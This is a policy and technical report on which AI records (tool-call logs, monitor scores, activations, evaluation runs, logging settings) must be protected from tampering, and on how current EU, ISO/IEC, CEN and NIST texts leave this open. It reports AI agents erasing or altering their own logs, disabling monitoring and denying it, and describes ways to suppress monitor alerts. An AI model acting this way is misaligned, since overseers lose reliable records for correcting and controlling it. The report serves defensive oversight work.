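# Specifying which AI logs and telemetry must be protected from tampering

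## What the records are and what tampering does to them

Companies that build and run AI systems keep records of what those systems do. Some are ordinary computer logs, such as lists of who signed in to a server. Others are specific to AI systems, such as the prompts users typed, the tools a model called and its safety test results. Developers, auditors and regulators rely on these records to decide whether a system is safe enough to release or keep running, and a secretly altered record can lead them to the wrong decision. A security rule may therefore require developers to protect these records from tampering, often using a term as broad as "safety-relevant data".

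Suppose a company has a rule to "protect safety-relevant logs" and uses an AI agent (a language model that calls tools in a loop until it finishes a task) to reconcile its invoices. A second program, the monitor, reads each step the agent takes and gives it a suspicion score between 0 and 1. If the score is above 0.80, the monitor raises an alert and a person reviews it. An engineer has to decide whether the rule covers the scores.

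The alerts look like log entries and clearly bear on safety. The scores are stored in the same database as processor load and disk usage, thousands are added every hour, and nearly all of them are unremarkable. The rule's wording supports either protecting the scores or leaving them out. One engineer would leave them out, but another would object that an alert is only a score that crossed a threshold, so anyone who can change the scores can choose which alerts exist.

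### The records

A log is a stored series of entries, each recording an event, state, input, output or decision of an AI system. This definition closely follows ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a draft international standard on AI system logging. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) noted that the draft had reached its last stage before publication by June 2026. The *Cybersecurity Log Management Planning Guide* (2023), a draft from the American standards institute NIST, defines a log more broadly as a record of events within an organisation's computing assets. This includes the sign-in record of a server that only stores the model.

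A log entry is the basic unit of a log. ISO/IEC lists its usual parts as a timestamp, a source, a code for the type of event, a payload (the data itself) and a severity label. The monitor's alert might look like this:

`2026-10-07T09:14:22Z | monitor-2 | ALERT | run 118, step 14, score 0.91 | high`

Telemetry is the stream of measurements that a running system sends out continuously. Here it is the scores themselves, one a second:

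`monitor-2 score | 09:14:20 0.12 | 09:14:21 0.15 | 09:14:22 0.91`

ISO/IEC treats telemetry as continuous logging, though engineers often think of it as separate from logs. It treats the recording of events triggered by a crossed threshold as conditional logging. If the company's rule used these definitions, "logs" would cover both the score and the alert, but the engineer still wouldn't know what "safety-relevant" covers.

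An agent trace is the ordered record of one agent run, with its instructions, model outputs, tool calls, tool results and approvals:

`run 118 | step 14 | tool call: read_file payroll/september.csv | result: 212 rows | approval: none`

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) describes where most of a trace comes from. The agent's software starts a list with the standing instructions and the user's request, then passes it to the model. It appends the model's answer, runs any tool the answer calls for, appends the result and sends the list back to the model, repeating until the task is done or the step limit is reached. The list also holds the model's intermediate reasoning. How much of the list the user sees depends on the channel and the display settings, so a rule that protects "the conversation" could miss much of the trace. Pirch and colleagues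 do not list human approvals among the contents, so anyone assembling a full trace may have to get them from elsewhere.

Activations are the numbers a neural network computes inside its layers while processing an input:

`run 118 | step 14 | layer 40 | token 7 | 0.18, -1.42, 0.03, ...`

The row has thousands of numbers, and there is one row for every layer and every token (a word or piece of a word). Nobody can read them by eye, but researchers have tools that pick out patterns in them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes episodes in which earlier versions of the model tried to get round restrictions. When Anthropic investigated these episodes, it found activation patterns that it links with concealment, even where the model's outputs and written reasoning left the matter unclear.

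Evaluation output is what a test of a model produces: transcripts, scores, grader judgements and the settings that the testers used.

`test 0231 | build 5.2-rc1 | tools: off | grader: pass | score 1.0`

The settings matter as much as the score. This model could not open the payroll file with its tools switched off, so a reader who sees "pass" without "tools: off" will be misled about the model.

### Recording, keeping and protecting

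A duty "to log" can mean recording an event, keeping the record, or protecting it. Recording an event means writing an entry when it happens. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) reports that compliance guides call for this rather than piecing entries together at the end of the job. Keeping the record means storing it for as long as someone may need it. Protecting it means making sure the auditor later reads what the system originally wrote.

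A company can easily keep logs without protecting them. The ISO/IEC draft describes storage and retention as one logging activity and integrity checking as another, and it allows logging to include only some of these activities. A company could therefore have "logging" in that sense without checking integrity, though the draft separately requires organisations to work out what integrity protection they need.

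Suppose the invoice company's agent software writes every step to a file on the machine where the agent works. Each night a backup program copies the file to a storage service, which holds it for a year. The company therefore records every event and keeps every record, but the agent's account can also write to the file. At ten in the morning, somebody uses that account to change the line for step 14 so that it names an invoice file instead of the payroll file. That night the backup program copies the changed version. Eleven months later, an auditor finds a full year of well-formed entries, and the false one looks like all the others.

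Pirch and colleagues examined four popular open-source agents that people run on their own computers. All four enforced file access at the same privilege level at which they processed incoming messages. Someone who took over such an agent would therefore probably face few barriers to tampering with the log files it can reach. The study did not cover hosted products, which control the agent's environment more tightly.

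Recording and keeping can also fail without any tampering. Suppose the telemetry database replaces its one-per-second scores with hourly averages after two weeks. The 0.91 is then lost in an average of about 0.13. The company has failed to keep the record, but no one has tampered with it, because tampering means *unauthorised* change and the company chose this setting. If the monitor had crashed under heavy load at 09:14, the company would have failed to record the event at all. Stronger access controls on the database would not prevent either failure.

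### Integrity

A record has integrity if it is accurate and complete, with nothing altered, added or removed. *Public Printing and Documents*, the title of the U.S. Code that contains the federal information-security rules, defines integrity as "guarding against improper information modification or destruction". It lists two other aims of information security alongside integrity, which are confidentiality (preserving authorised limits on access and disclosure) and availability (timely and reliable access to the information).

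The alert log can lose any one of these properties while keeping the others. If an intruder copies the log and posts it online, it loses confidentiality, but every entry is still true. If the storage service is down on the day of an investigation, the log loses availability. If someone changes 0.91 to 0.41, the log stays private and accessible but loses integrity, because that entry is now false. Deletion damages both integrity and availability. The statute also includes authenticity and nonrepudiation under integrity, so an entry must come from the source it names, and that source must not be able to deny it later.

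People confuse confidentiality with protection from tampering, usually because of encryption. Encryption stops strangers from reading a log, but anyone with the right permission can delete an encrypted file as easily as a plain one. Confidentiality still matters for AI logs. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that a complete log may contain the whole task, the model's intermediate reasoning and personal data that the agent retrieved, which makes it worth stealing. That is a reason to add confidentiality to the rule as a separate requirement.

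A tamper-resistant record is hard to change, while a tamper-evident record may be easy to change but shows afterwards that it was changed. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* requires modifications, deletions and gaps to be detectable. A log that only one administrator can write to resists tampering by everyone else, but if she edits it, there is no sign that she did. If half the company can edit a log, but an outside auditor holds a fingerprint of each day's entries (a short code computed from their content), the auditor will know when someone has altered them. The auditor can't recover the original entry from the fingerprint, so a second copy of the log is still needed.

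Writers do not always distinguish tamper resistance from tamper evidence. *Authorization Architectures* uses "tamper-resistant logging" for both append-only storage, which makes records hard to change, and hash-chained records, which make changes visible. Either may therefore satisfy a clause that asks only for "tamper-resistant" logs.

### The forms of tampering

Tampering is the unauthorised alteration, deletion, insertion, reordering or suppression of records. For run 118 that could mean:

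- Alteration: someone changes the score at step 14 from 0.91 to 0.41.
- Deletion: someone removes the alert entry.
- Insertion: someone adds an entry showing that a manager approved the payroll read, which no manager did.
- Reordering: someone moves a genuine approval from 09:20 to 09:10, so that it seems to come before the act.
- Suppression before writing: someone raises the alert threshold from 0.80 to 0.95 before the run starts, and the monitor never writes an alert.

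*Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which proposes a tamper-evident log for agents, uses a slightly different list: editing, deletion and reordering, to which it adds equivocation, which means showing different histories to different checkers. For example, the company might show its regulator a log without the alert and its insurer a log with it. Each log is internally consistent, so the regulator and the insurer can detect the fraud only by comparing them. In the terms above, equivocation is alteration or deletion in one reader's copy.

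Suppression leaves a stored log that exactly matches what the system wrote, so checking the log for changes won't reveal it. Every other form of tampering makes the stored log differ from what the system wrote, and a good enough check can find the difference. *Agent Flight Recorder* acknowledges a similar limit in its own design. Once an attacker fully controls the machine, the design can still protect earlier entries, but it cannot guarantee that new ones are true.

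If someone raised the threshold, the alert log for run 118 is correct in showing no alert, because none went off. The only traces of what happened are the 0.91 score in the telemetry and the record of the changed setting. If a company protects its alert log but leaves the scores editable, someone can still suppress an alert without touching the protected log.

### Who might tamper

Outside intruders tamper with records to avoid discovery, which is the most familiar motive. *Authorization Architectures* describes the loop that results when an attacker who compromises an agent can also erase the evidence of the compromise.

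Tampering can come from an employee who already has a password. According to the information-technology pages of Sinclair, an American college, integrity means keeping unauthorised users from making changes and authorised users from making unauthorised changes. A tester who runs an evaluation with the wrong settings, then edits the log to show the right ones, may not think of this as tampering.

Tampering by the organisation itself is hard to classify as unauthorised. A company facing a launch date, a lawsuit or a regulator's questions may want to change the record of a failed safety test. It owns the servers and employs the administrators, and it can say afterwards that it had authorised the change. The word "unauthorised" therefore constrains the organisation only if permission has to come from a rule that it cannot rewrite after the fact. Technical protections that the organisation controls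 also do little to constrain it. *Agent Flight Recorder* bases its guarantees on things outside the machine that it logs, such as an off-site copy or verification keys that the attacker does not hold, so the guarantees fail if the company controls all of those.

AI agents with write access are the newest entry on the list. Companies now let agents work for long stretches on machines where they can change files, including logs. The Straits Times' *Rogue OpenAI agents covered up tracks after hacking government websites, report says*, a news-agency story from October 2026, reports that OpenAI acknowledged in late August that its models had sometimes tried to erase or modify their own activity logs during internal tests. The attempts failed. Later in October, ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reported OpenAI's statement that agents had weakened internal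 safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, and that one of them then denied it. Weakened monitoring can amount to suppression, since a monitor that isn't running produces no alerts. These reports don't establish how common the problem is, because "sometimes" is not a rate and Anthropic describes comparable behaviour in its own earlier model versions as very rare. But they do show that a log's designer can no longer treat the agent as a neutral source of entries. According to *Authorization Architectures*, NIST's cybersecurity centre has reached the same conclusion and calls for logs that resist tampering by the agents themselves.

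A rule against tampering is better if it leaves out motive, because it is hard to determine whether an agent meant to tamper. The security firm Asymmetric Security analysed the agents in the Straits Times story and could not tell whether they had covered their tracks deliberately. An agent that deletes a log to free up disk space destroys the same evidence as one that deletes it to hide something, and a definition based on unauthorised change covers both.

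In a working paper, the economists Joshua Gans and Richard Holden model an agent that can choose a forbidden action and try to conceal it. Nordqvist (2026) summarises the paper in *AI agent audits depend on records the agent cannot erase*. In their model, more frequent audits deter some violations but can lead the agent to conceal the remaining ones more thoroughly. This result is theoretical, as Nordqvist stresses, and does not prove that deployed agents behave this way.

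An audit catches a violation only if the auditor picks that run and the evidence is still there, so better concealment can cancel out the benefit of more checks. In a hypothetical case, if auditors check 40% of runs and the evidence survives in half of the bad ones, they catch 20% of violations. If they check 80% of runs but better concealment cuts the survival of evidence to a quarter, they still catch 20%.

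## What current laws and standards name, and what they leave open

An audit can find only what survives in the records, so a lot depends on which records a company has to protect. The engineer with the invoice agent might hope that a law or standard has already settled this. Five records based on the earlier examples can show whether any has:

- Tool-call log: the entry showing that the agent opened the payroll file at step 14 of run 118.
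- Monitor score: the 0.91 that the monitor gave that step.
- Stored activations: the row of numbers from layer 40 at the same step.
- Failed evaluation run: a repeat of test 0231 with the tools switched on, which the model fails.
- Change to logging settings: the entry showing that someone raised the alert threshold from 0.80 to 0.95.

For each record, the engineer needs to know whether anyone must make or keep it, and whether anyone must protect it from change. A rule can settle one question without settling the other.

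### The EU AI Act

Most duties in the EU's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as hiring. Annex I lists product-safety laws, such as those on toys and medical devices, and an AI system can be high-risk if it is part of a product that those laws cover. Reconciling invoices almost certainly falls under neither annex, so the company would have no logging duty under these rules. If the company also had the agent sort job applications, that would be an Annex III use.

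*Article 12* of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)". A system must be able to record events "relevant for" three purposes: identifying situations in which it may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification, helping the provider monitor it once it is on the market, and helping the deployer monitor its operation. For most high-risk systems, the article does not list the events.

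This wording is consistent with both sides of the argument about the 0.91 score. The company identifies risky situations by watching for high scores, so the score looks relevant to the first purpose. But the alert arguably identifies those situations already, which would make the score only an input to it. The case for the tool-call log is stronger, since a deployer can hardly monitor an agent without knowing what it did. Even so, a provider could argue that the final ranking of applicants is the only event that matters.

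A changed threshold is harder to classify under the EU AI Act. The Act defines a substantial modification as a change to a system already on the market that the provider did not foresee or plan in its initial conformity assessment (the check that the system meets the Act's requirements). The change must also affect compliance with those requirements or alter the system's intended purpose. The European Commission's *Article 12* page includes the logging duty among those requirements. If an administrator switched off logging altogether, the system might stop complying, and it would have to be able to record that logging had been switched off. Raising a threshold from 0.80 to 0.95 is less clearly a substantial modification. A provider that had described the threshold as adjustable in its initial assessment could also say that it had foreseen the change, which would then fall outside the definition.

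Article 12 does have a fixed list for one kind of system, remote biometric identification, which picks people out at a distance, for example by their faces. At a minimum, the system must be able to record:

- the start and end of each period of use;
- the reference database against which it checked the input;
- the input data that led to a match;
- the identity of the people who verified the result.

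Two inspectors with the same logs would probably agree on whether these items were there. However, the list includes input data only where the search led to a match, so it does not cover the image of a wanted person whom the system fails to recognise. An investigator would have to rely on the three general purposes to argue that the provider should have built the system so that it could record that image.

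Article 12 of the EU AI Act does not require anyone to keep logs unaltered, and neither do the neighbouring articles. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to retain the logs they control, normally for at least six months. Article 15 requires cybersecurity, but it mainly addresses attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter a system's use, outputs or performance. Editing a stored log does not alter the system in any of these ways, and an employee or the AI agent itself may not count as a third party.

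Article 73(6) comes closest to protecting evidence. After a serious incident, a provider must investigate, and it must inform the authorities before altering the AI system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Wiping the logs could breach this rule if they count as part of the system. But under the ISO/IEC draft standard on AI logging, the storage used for logging is not necessarily part of the AI system. A provider that keeps its logs with a separate storage service might therefore argue that wiping them does not alter the system.

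The Act covers the failed evaluation run more clearly. Annex IV lists test logs and dated, signed test reports among the technical documentation for a high-risk system. If test 0231 was part of testing the hiring system, its log belongs in that documentation. The signature shows who vouched for the report, but the annex doesn't require any protection for the test logs behind it.

None of these high-risk duties binds the company yet. EU lawmakers postponed Article 12, which now applies to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 (originally August 2026) and to Annex I systems from 2 August 2028.

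### The draft logging standards

Technical standards could supply the detail that Article 12 lacks. Once the Commission cites a European standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the part of the law that the standard covers. Two drafts deal with logging. Smith explains that the international draft, from ISO/IEC, provides the technical specification, while the European draft adapts that work to the AI Act. The European draft is *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), also known as prEN 18229-1, from CEN, one of the EU's recognised standards bodies.

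It is unclear whether the international standard has been published. A German project record gives it a 2026 publication number, ISO/IEC 24970:2026, but an undated repository entry for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* still lists it as a final draft. CEN has scheduled its own standard for publication on 30 May 2027, only six months before Article 12 starts to apply to hiring systems. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* reports that the first finished standard written for the Act covers quality management. That standard becomes applicable on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026).

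The November 2025 version of the ISO/IEC draft lists eight kinds of log content: time-stamped events, status snapshots, sensor or input data, outputs, decisions, error messages, environmental context and annotations. Each of the five test records could fit one of these kinds. Status snapshots include "model state", which might cover activations, and the draft allows logging during testing as well as in use. But the list does not require anyone to record anything, because the draft introduces it with the words "can include". In standards, "can" marks a possibility, "should" a recommendation and "shall" a requirement.

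The draft also groups the triggers, which are the occurrences that cause a system to write an entry:

- Operation: software errors, outlier inputs, potential attacks, user requests and their outcomes, and the transmission of user information.
- Automated monitoring: adversarial attacks, unwanted bias, inputs from outside the system's intended domain, and model drift (a gradual change in how the model performs). This group also covers logging during model development for later audits.
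- Human oversight, which includes interventions by users or operators.

Many of these triggers suit software that breaks or comes under attack. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary from the German electrical engineering association, similarly lists error codes, severity levels, failed operations, retry attempts and recovery steps as what each entry should contain. Nothing failed in the payroll read at step 14, when the agent requested a file and the computer returned 212 rows. The user's original request would trigger an entry, and a monitor might trigger another, but a successful tool call is not itself a listed trigger.

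Under the ISO/IEC draft, an organisation has to consider risk when it decides which events to detect, which of them are relevant and which relevant ones to log, and it has to weigh the "most effective and efficient way to manage the risk". A company that thinks payroll data is its main exposure will log file reads, while one that worries about biased rankings may log only the rankings, and both could comply. But the draft limits this freedom by requiring the technical documentation to explain and justify the criteria for relevance and for logging. An auditor can therefore ask why the company left out the scores, and a missing or weak answer would count against it.

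The draft takes the same approach to integrity. The organisation has to identify its integrity requirements and protect information in a way that accounts for the different purposes of logging. Logs that a developer uses to fix faults may therefore need different protection from logs that a service provider uses to watch for attacks. The draft sets no minimum, so an organisation could comply by identifying a weak requirement and meeting it. VDE reports that the organisation's own governance scheme determines who can read, write or delete logs, while outsiders who receive logs have to guarantee their confidentiality, integrity and availability. If VDE's summary is right, the draft sets more definite requirements for copies held by outsiders, such as auditors, than for the organisation's original logs.

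The CEN draft defines an event very broadly, as a "change of states of any type" or a change in a particular set of circumstances. Its examples range from a device switching off to changes in processor use, security status and data-integrity metrics. Almost everything a computer does changes some state, so the definition excludes very little. One note also counts an expected change that does not happen as an event, which is useful against suppression. If the monitor sends a score every second and then stops for ten minutes, the gap is an event to log.

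CEN's definition of traceability is more selective. For the purposes of Article 12, it means being able to reconstruct from the system's automatic logs "a sufficient account of how the system was functioning". The account is sufficient if a provider or an authority can verify that the system matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. An authority checking whether a hiring agent stayed within its purpose would want to know that it had opened a payroll file, and the tool-call log is the obvious place to check. It is less clear that the authority would need the 0.91 score, and activations seem even less relevant. People could reasonably disagree about how much detail makes an account "sufficient".

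The provider must determine the right level of traceability, based partly on the hazardous situations it has identified. For example, a longer retention period applies if the harm could be irreversible. The contents list in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German edition of the same draft, groups events into those that help analyse hazardous situations, those that point to a substantial modification, those for post-market monitoring and those that help the deployer. These groups closely follow the purposes in Article 12. The list also includes a clause on "Log protection, life cycle coverage and privacy", so the European draft at least treats log protection as a subject of its own, though the clause's title doesn't specify how strong the protection has to be.

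### The EU code for the most capable models

The invoice company licenses its model from a developer, which holds records the company never sees, including most evaluation results. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of practice, sets out one way for developers of the most capable general-purpose models to meet their duties under the AI Act. The experts who led the drafting expected it to concern only about 5 to 15 companies. It covers models but not the systems that other companies build on them, which fall under other rules.

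One of its recitals (introductory paragraphs that explain a text's purpose) states that information about a serious incident is often dispersed and "may be lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time the developer hears of the incident. Developers therefore need to keep track of relevant information beforehand. The recital is about loss in general and does not mention deliberate alteration.

Commitment 9 of the chapter turns this into nine items that a developer has to track, document and report. They include the chain of events that led to the incident and a root cause analysis that covers the model's outputs, the inputs behind them and any safety measures that failed or were circumvented. To write that analysis for a harmful agent run, the developer would need much of the trace. But the duty extends only to "the best of their knowledge", and a developer that lacks some of the information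 can say so in its report. If an agent had erased its own trace, the developer could still meet the commitment with an honest but incomplete report.

Before an incident, the developer has more choice. It must monitor the model after release and take account of a set of example methods, which include privacy-preserving logging of inputs and outputs and monitoring aspects of the model that outsiders cannot see, such as hidden reasoning. For this purpose, it could record tool calls and scores from its monitors, or rely more on user feedback and bug bounties.

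The European Commission chapter is more exact about evaluations. The developer must report to the Commission's AI Office all evaluation results relevant to understanding the model's systemic risks, and explain how it ran and scored the tests. If test 0231 is relevant to such a risk, the report must include the failure. The developer must also provide at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more.

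The chapter sets rules for drawing random samples of transcripts but none for protecting the transcripts until then. Suppose an evaluation produces 200 transcripts, ten of which show the model behaving dangerously. Five random samples would include at least one of the ten about 23% of the time. If somebody deleted the ten beforehand, the five samples the AI Office received would look ordinary, and asking for fifty more would not help.

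To protect the integrity of outside evaluations, the chapter has developers agree not to store or analyse the inputs and outputs of external test runs without the evaluators' express permission. This stops a developer from learning the test, but it doesn't address tampering with records, and it may leave the evaluator with the only complete record of the run.

Evaluation teams are supposed to have access to activations where appropriate, but developers have no duty to store them. The nearest duty to record changes to settings is in Commitment 10, which requires developers to keep track of the "key decisions" in their risk assessment and mitigation. Developers would have to judge whether moving an alert threshold counts. They also don't have to collect this information in one place until the AI Office asks for it. Developers can more easily leave out inconvenient details when they compile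 a record a year after a decision than when they log it the same day.

The security measures in Commitment 6 and Appendix 4 leave these gaps open because they mostly protect the model's parameters, the learned numbers that make up the model. Since anyone who copies the parameters has the model, developers must keep a register of every device that stores unreleased parameters, encrypt the parameters, limit who can access them and harden the software interfaces to them. The appendix also requires developers to check training data for signs of tampering, but it does not name logs, agent traces or evaluation records.

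Some of the measures in the European Commission's chapter, such as strong passwords and intrusion detection, would protect records incidentally by making it harder for outsiders to reach any file on the network. The chapter also lists AI models among possible insider threats. Its measures against that threat include sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) to stop a model from copying itself out, but none is meant to stop a model from editing its own logs. The security duties end once a developer publishes the model's parameters or securely deletes them, while evaluation documentation must be kept for at least ten years after the model's release. A developer that publishes the parameters two years after release must therefore keep the documentation for at least eight more years without being bound by these security duties.

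### American controls and the management standard

NIST has a much more direct rule against tampering, though not one written for AI. Its Special Publication 800-53 is a catalogue of security controls for federal computer systems that many private companies also use. Four of its audit controls matter here:

- AU-2 requires an organisation to choose which types of event to log, explain why they are enough for investigating incidents afterwards, and review the choice.
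- AU-3 sets the contents of an entry: what happened, when and where, its source and outcome, and who or what was involved.
- AU-9 requires the organisation to protect audit information and logging tools from unauthorised access, modification and deletion.
- AU-10 requires evidence that ties a person, or a process acting for that person, to certain actions, so that they can't deny them later. The organisation decides which actions.

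AU-9 requires companies to protect audit information, and the EU texts have no similar rule. NIST counts an audit log's settings as audit information, so an administrator who changes what the log records is tampering, as is one who edits an entry. But what a company treats as audit information depends largely on which events it chose to log under AU-2. If the invoice company regards suspicion scores as performance data, it could meet AU-9 in full and leave the scores editable. In 2025 NIST proposed a set of overlays for AI, which adapt the catalogue to particular kinds of system. An overlay for agents could remove much of this choice by naming the events that the company has to log.

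ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2026), the new European edition of its standard for managing AI within an organisation, also has a control on event logs (A.6.2.8). Under this control, the organisation should determine at which stages of a system's life to keep event logs, at minimum while the system is in use. The control is more specific about when to log than about what to log.

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the developers of the most capable models, relies mainly on disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework and summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, and report critical safety incidents to the state. The framework must cover how they secure unreleased model weights. A failed evaluation might surface in a published summary, but the law does not list the logs behind the summary or require developers to protect them from change, so readers have to trust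 that the summary matches the logs.

### The five records compared

The table shows whether each main text requires a company it covers to make, keep or report the five records. The last column shows whether the company must also protect those records from change. "Undecided" means two careful readers could disagree, and the word after it gives the reason.

| Text | Tool-call log | Monitor score | Stored activations | Failed evaluation run | Change to logging settings | Protection from change |
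|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Undecided: purpose | Undecided: purpose | Undecided: purpose | Covered | Undecided: purpose | No express duty |
| ISO/IEC logging draft | Undecided: discretion | Undecided: discretion | Undecided: discretion | Undecided: discretion | Undecided: discretion | Organisation identifies its own requirements |
| CEN logging draft | Undecided: adjective | Undecided: adjective | Undecided: adjective | Undecided: discretion | Undecided: purpose | Separate clause on log protection |
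| European Commission code chapter | Undecided: discretion | Undecided: discretion | Not covered | Covered | Undecided: adjective | No express duty for records |
| NIST audit controls | Undecided: discretion | Undecided: discretion | Undecided: discretion | Undecided: discretion | Covered for audit logs | Required for audit information |

Of the 25 entries on coverage, 21 are undecided, though some are closer calls than others. For example, a lawyer might argue that CEN's definition of traceability already covers the tool-call log. The failed evaluation run has the most clear entries, with two. Regulators have long asked for test results, whereas agent traces and monitor scores are newer kinds of evidence.

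In 12 of the undecided entries, the rule leaves the choice to the regulated firm. Such a rule can be clearly worded, but outsiders can't tell from it alone which records a given firm protects. An auditor has to get the firm's own list and can then check whether the firm followed it, but has much less basis for judging whether the list is too short. The ISO/IEC draft and AU-2 require firms to give reasons for their choices, which helps if somebody reads the reasons before an incident.

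Five entries are explained by a text that states a purpose for logging but doesn't list the events to log. Under the EU AI Act, a firm doesn't have the final say on which events are relevant for identifying a risk, because a court or regulator could overrule it. Until one does, the firm has to guess. It may well leave events out to save storage, and if that was wrong, it will find out only after the missing records have become important.

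The other four entries depend on how the reader interprets an adjective, which is "sufficient" in the CEN draft and "key" in the code. Defining such a word doesn't always help. The European Commission chapter defines "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose" of assessing or mitigating systemic risk, which leaves the reader to decide what is suitable. Its glossary does not define "relevant", although the duties on evaluation results and incident information depend on that word.

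For anyone worried about tampering, the EU AI Act's lack of a clear integrity requirement for logs is a more serious problem than the undecided entries in its row. A company could resolve all of those entries in favour of keeping the record, and store tool calls, scores, activations, test results and settings changes for the required period. It could still keep them in a file that the agent's own account can edit, as the invoice company did, and no provision on logging would clearly forbid it. The NIST controls have the opposite weakness, because they firmly require protection but define only loosely what must be protected. A company that had to follow both would be better placed, but it could still leave out the scores under both.

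### The case for leaving the list open

One reason these texts don't list every record is that developers "cannot fully know what is important to log until the system is running", according to the introduction to the ISO/IEC draft. The relevance of an event can also shift as users, operating conditions or interactions with other AI systems change. Logging adds complexity, can slow a system down and increases its footprint. A long compulsory list could make companies keep records that nobody reads and still miss the ones that turn out to matter.

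The invoice agent shows why this is plausible. When the company installed it, the agent could only read invoices, and a list written that week would probably have covered invoice numbers, amounts and approvals. Later somebody gave the agent access to a shared drive, and file paths became the most important thing to record. A fixed list would have been out of date within months. Face-recognition systems change less in this way, which may be why lawmakers felt able to write a list for them. Even that list omits missed matches.

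This is a good argument against a closed list, but a much weaker one against a minimum list that companies have to extend as they learn more. For biometric systems, Article 12 already combines four compulsory items with the three general purposes. Some facts about agents also seem stable enough to list now. Whatever job an agent does, an investigator will want to know which tools it called and who changed its logging settings. A regular review could cover the rest, since the CEN draft has a clause on continually reassessing which events to log.

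The argument also concerns which events to record, and it gives no reason to leave recorded events unprotected. If anything, uncertainty about relevance makes early protection more valuable. Suppose the company decides in March that the monitor scores are unimportant and stores them where any engineer can edit them. In September, a payroll leak makes them the main evidence. If the company locks the database that day, it can show that nobody has changed the scores since then, but it can't show that the scores from March to September are the ones the monitor wrote.

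The best argument against protecting everything in case it matters later is that it would be expensive, particularly for activations. But the daily fingerprint described in section 1 takes up almost no space however large the log is, and it would have let an auditor check the March scores in September. A company could reasonably apply something like it to records of uncertain relevance and save its stronger measures for those it already knows are important.

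The ISO/IEC introduction also raises the question of whether AI systems can adapt their own logging as conditions change, or whether people have to reconfigure it. If agents start to do this, an agent could decide what evidence exists of its own conduct. A list of relevant events might then need constant revision, but every version should include a record of who changed the logging settings and when.

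## Choosing the records by working back from safety decisions

Even a list that a company keeps revising needs a first version, which is easier to write by starting from the decisions that people make with the records and working back. The more obvious method is to go through the existing records and ask whether each seems relevant to safety, but almost any record looks relevant to someone who imagines the right accident. This is how the engineer with the invoice agent got stuck on the 0.91 score.

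A safety decision is a decision to release, restrict, pause, report or investigate an AI system because of the harm it could do. A record is safety-relevant if its alteration or loss could change one of these decisions. A company can find such records in six steps:

1. List the safety decisions that the company makes or may have to make.
2. For each decision, list the factual claims it rests on.
3. For each claim, list the records that support it or could contradict it.
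4. Ask whether changing or removing each record could change the decision.
5. Ask whether an independent record would expose the change.
6. Add the supporting records that people need to interpret the others, such as clock settings, model versions, logging settings and keys.

### From a decision to its records

Decisions to let a system keep running are easier to miss than releases and shutdowns, which somebody signs off. On 27 June 2026, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity by agents in an evaluation, and on-call staff decided that the evaluation could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Two weeks later, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Letting the evaluation continue was a safety decision, and the alert was part of the evidence available for it. A complete list of safety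 decisions therefore includes the times when somebody could have stopped the system but let it continue.

One decision for the invoice company is whether to keep letting the agent open files without asking. That decision rests on the claim that the agent opens only the files it needs, which is too vague to identify any particular record. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, argues that nobody can check a claim until it specifies its policy, its scope, the records that would settle it and who writes them. The auditor also needs a rule, fixed in advance, for reaching a verdict.

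Zhao invents a firm that claims "a person approves every external email". A checkable version of this claim covers every email with an attachment that the firm's AI agent sent outside the firm in March. Each email must fall within a grant, a recorded permission that names the recipient and the attachment's fingerprint, and a signed-in person must have approved the grant beforehand. The relevant records are the agent's own log, an authorisation server's log of grants, and a mail gateway's log of deliveries.

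For one email, the agent's log shows that somebody clicked "confirm" in the chat window, but the server's grant log has no matching grant. If the grant log is complete, that email disproves the claim. For another email, the firm lost an hour of the grant log while moving its storage, so the auditor can't tell whether a grant existed. The original sentence would have led the firm to protect the chat confirmations, but the exact version shows that the grant log matters more.

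The invoice company could rewrite its claim in the same way, to say that every file the agent opened in September was in a folder on version 3 of the approved list. The supporting records are the tool-call log, the approved list and the file server's access log. If someone changed step 14 in the tool-call log to name an invoice file, the claim would seem true and the agent would keep its access, so that log is safety-relevant.

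The 0.91 score bears on a different claim. Suppose the company also has to decide whether the agent can work overnight with only the monitor watching. That decision rests on the claim that every step scoring above 0.80 raises an alert. A score of 0.91 with no alert would disprove that claim, and changing the score to 0.41 would hide the failure. The answer to the engineer's question is therefore that the rule covers the scores if anyone relies on the monitor to decide how much freedom the agent gets.

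The form of the claim also affects how many entries matter. Zhao shows that a single violation can disprove a claim that every action complied with a policy, but supporting the claim requires evidence that covers every action. If a company says its agent "never" opens payroll files, every entry in the log matters, because a removed entry might have recorded the exception.

The removal question also applies to the fields within an entry. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) tests a decision record by leaving out one item at a time and checking what a reader can no longer explain, limit, re-derive or challenge. An employee who worked on Hugging Face's own account of the attack said that every destructive cloud command the agent sent carried the setting "DryRun=True", which tells the system to simulate the command (Fortune, 2026). A log with the command names but not their settings would have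 made a fairly cautious agent look like one trying to wipe servers.

### Independent and supporting records

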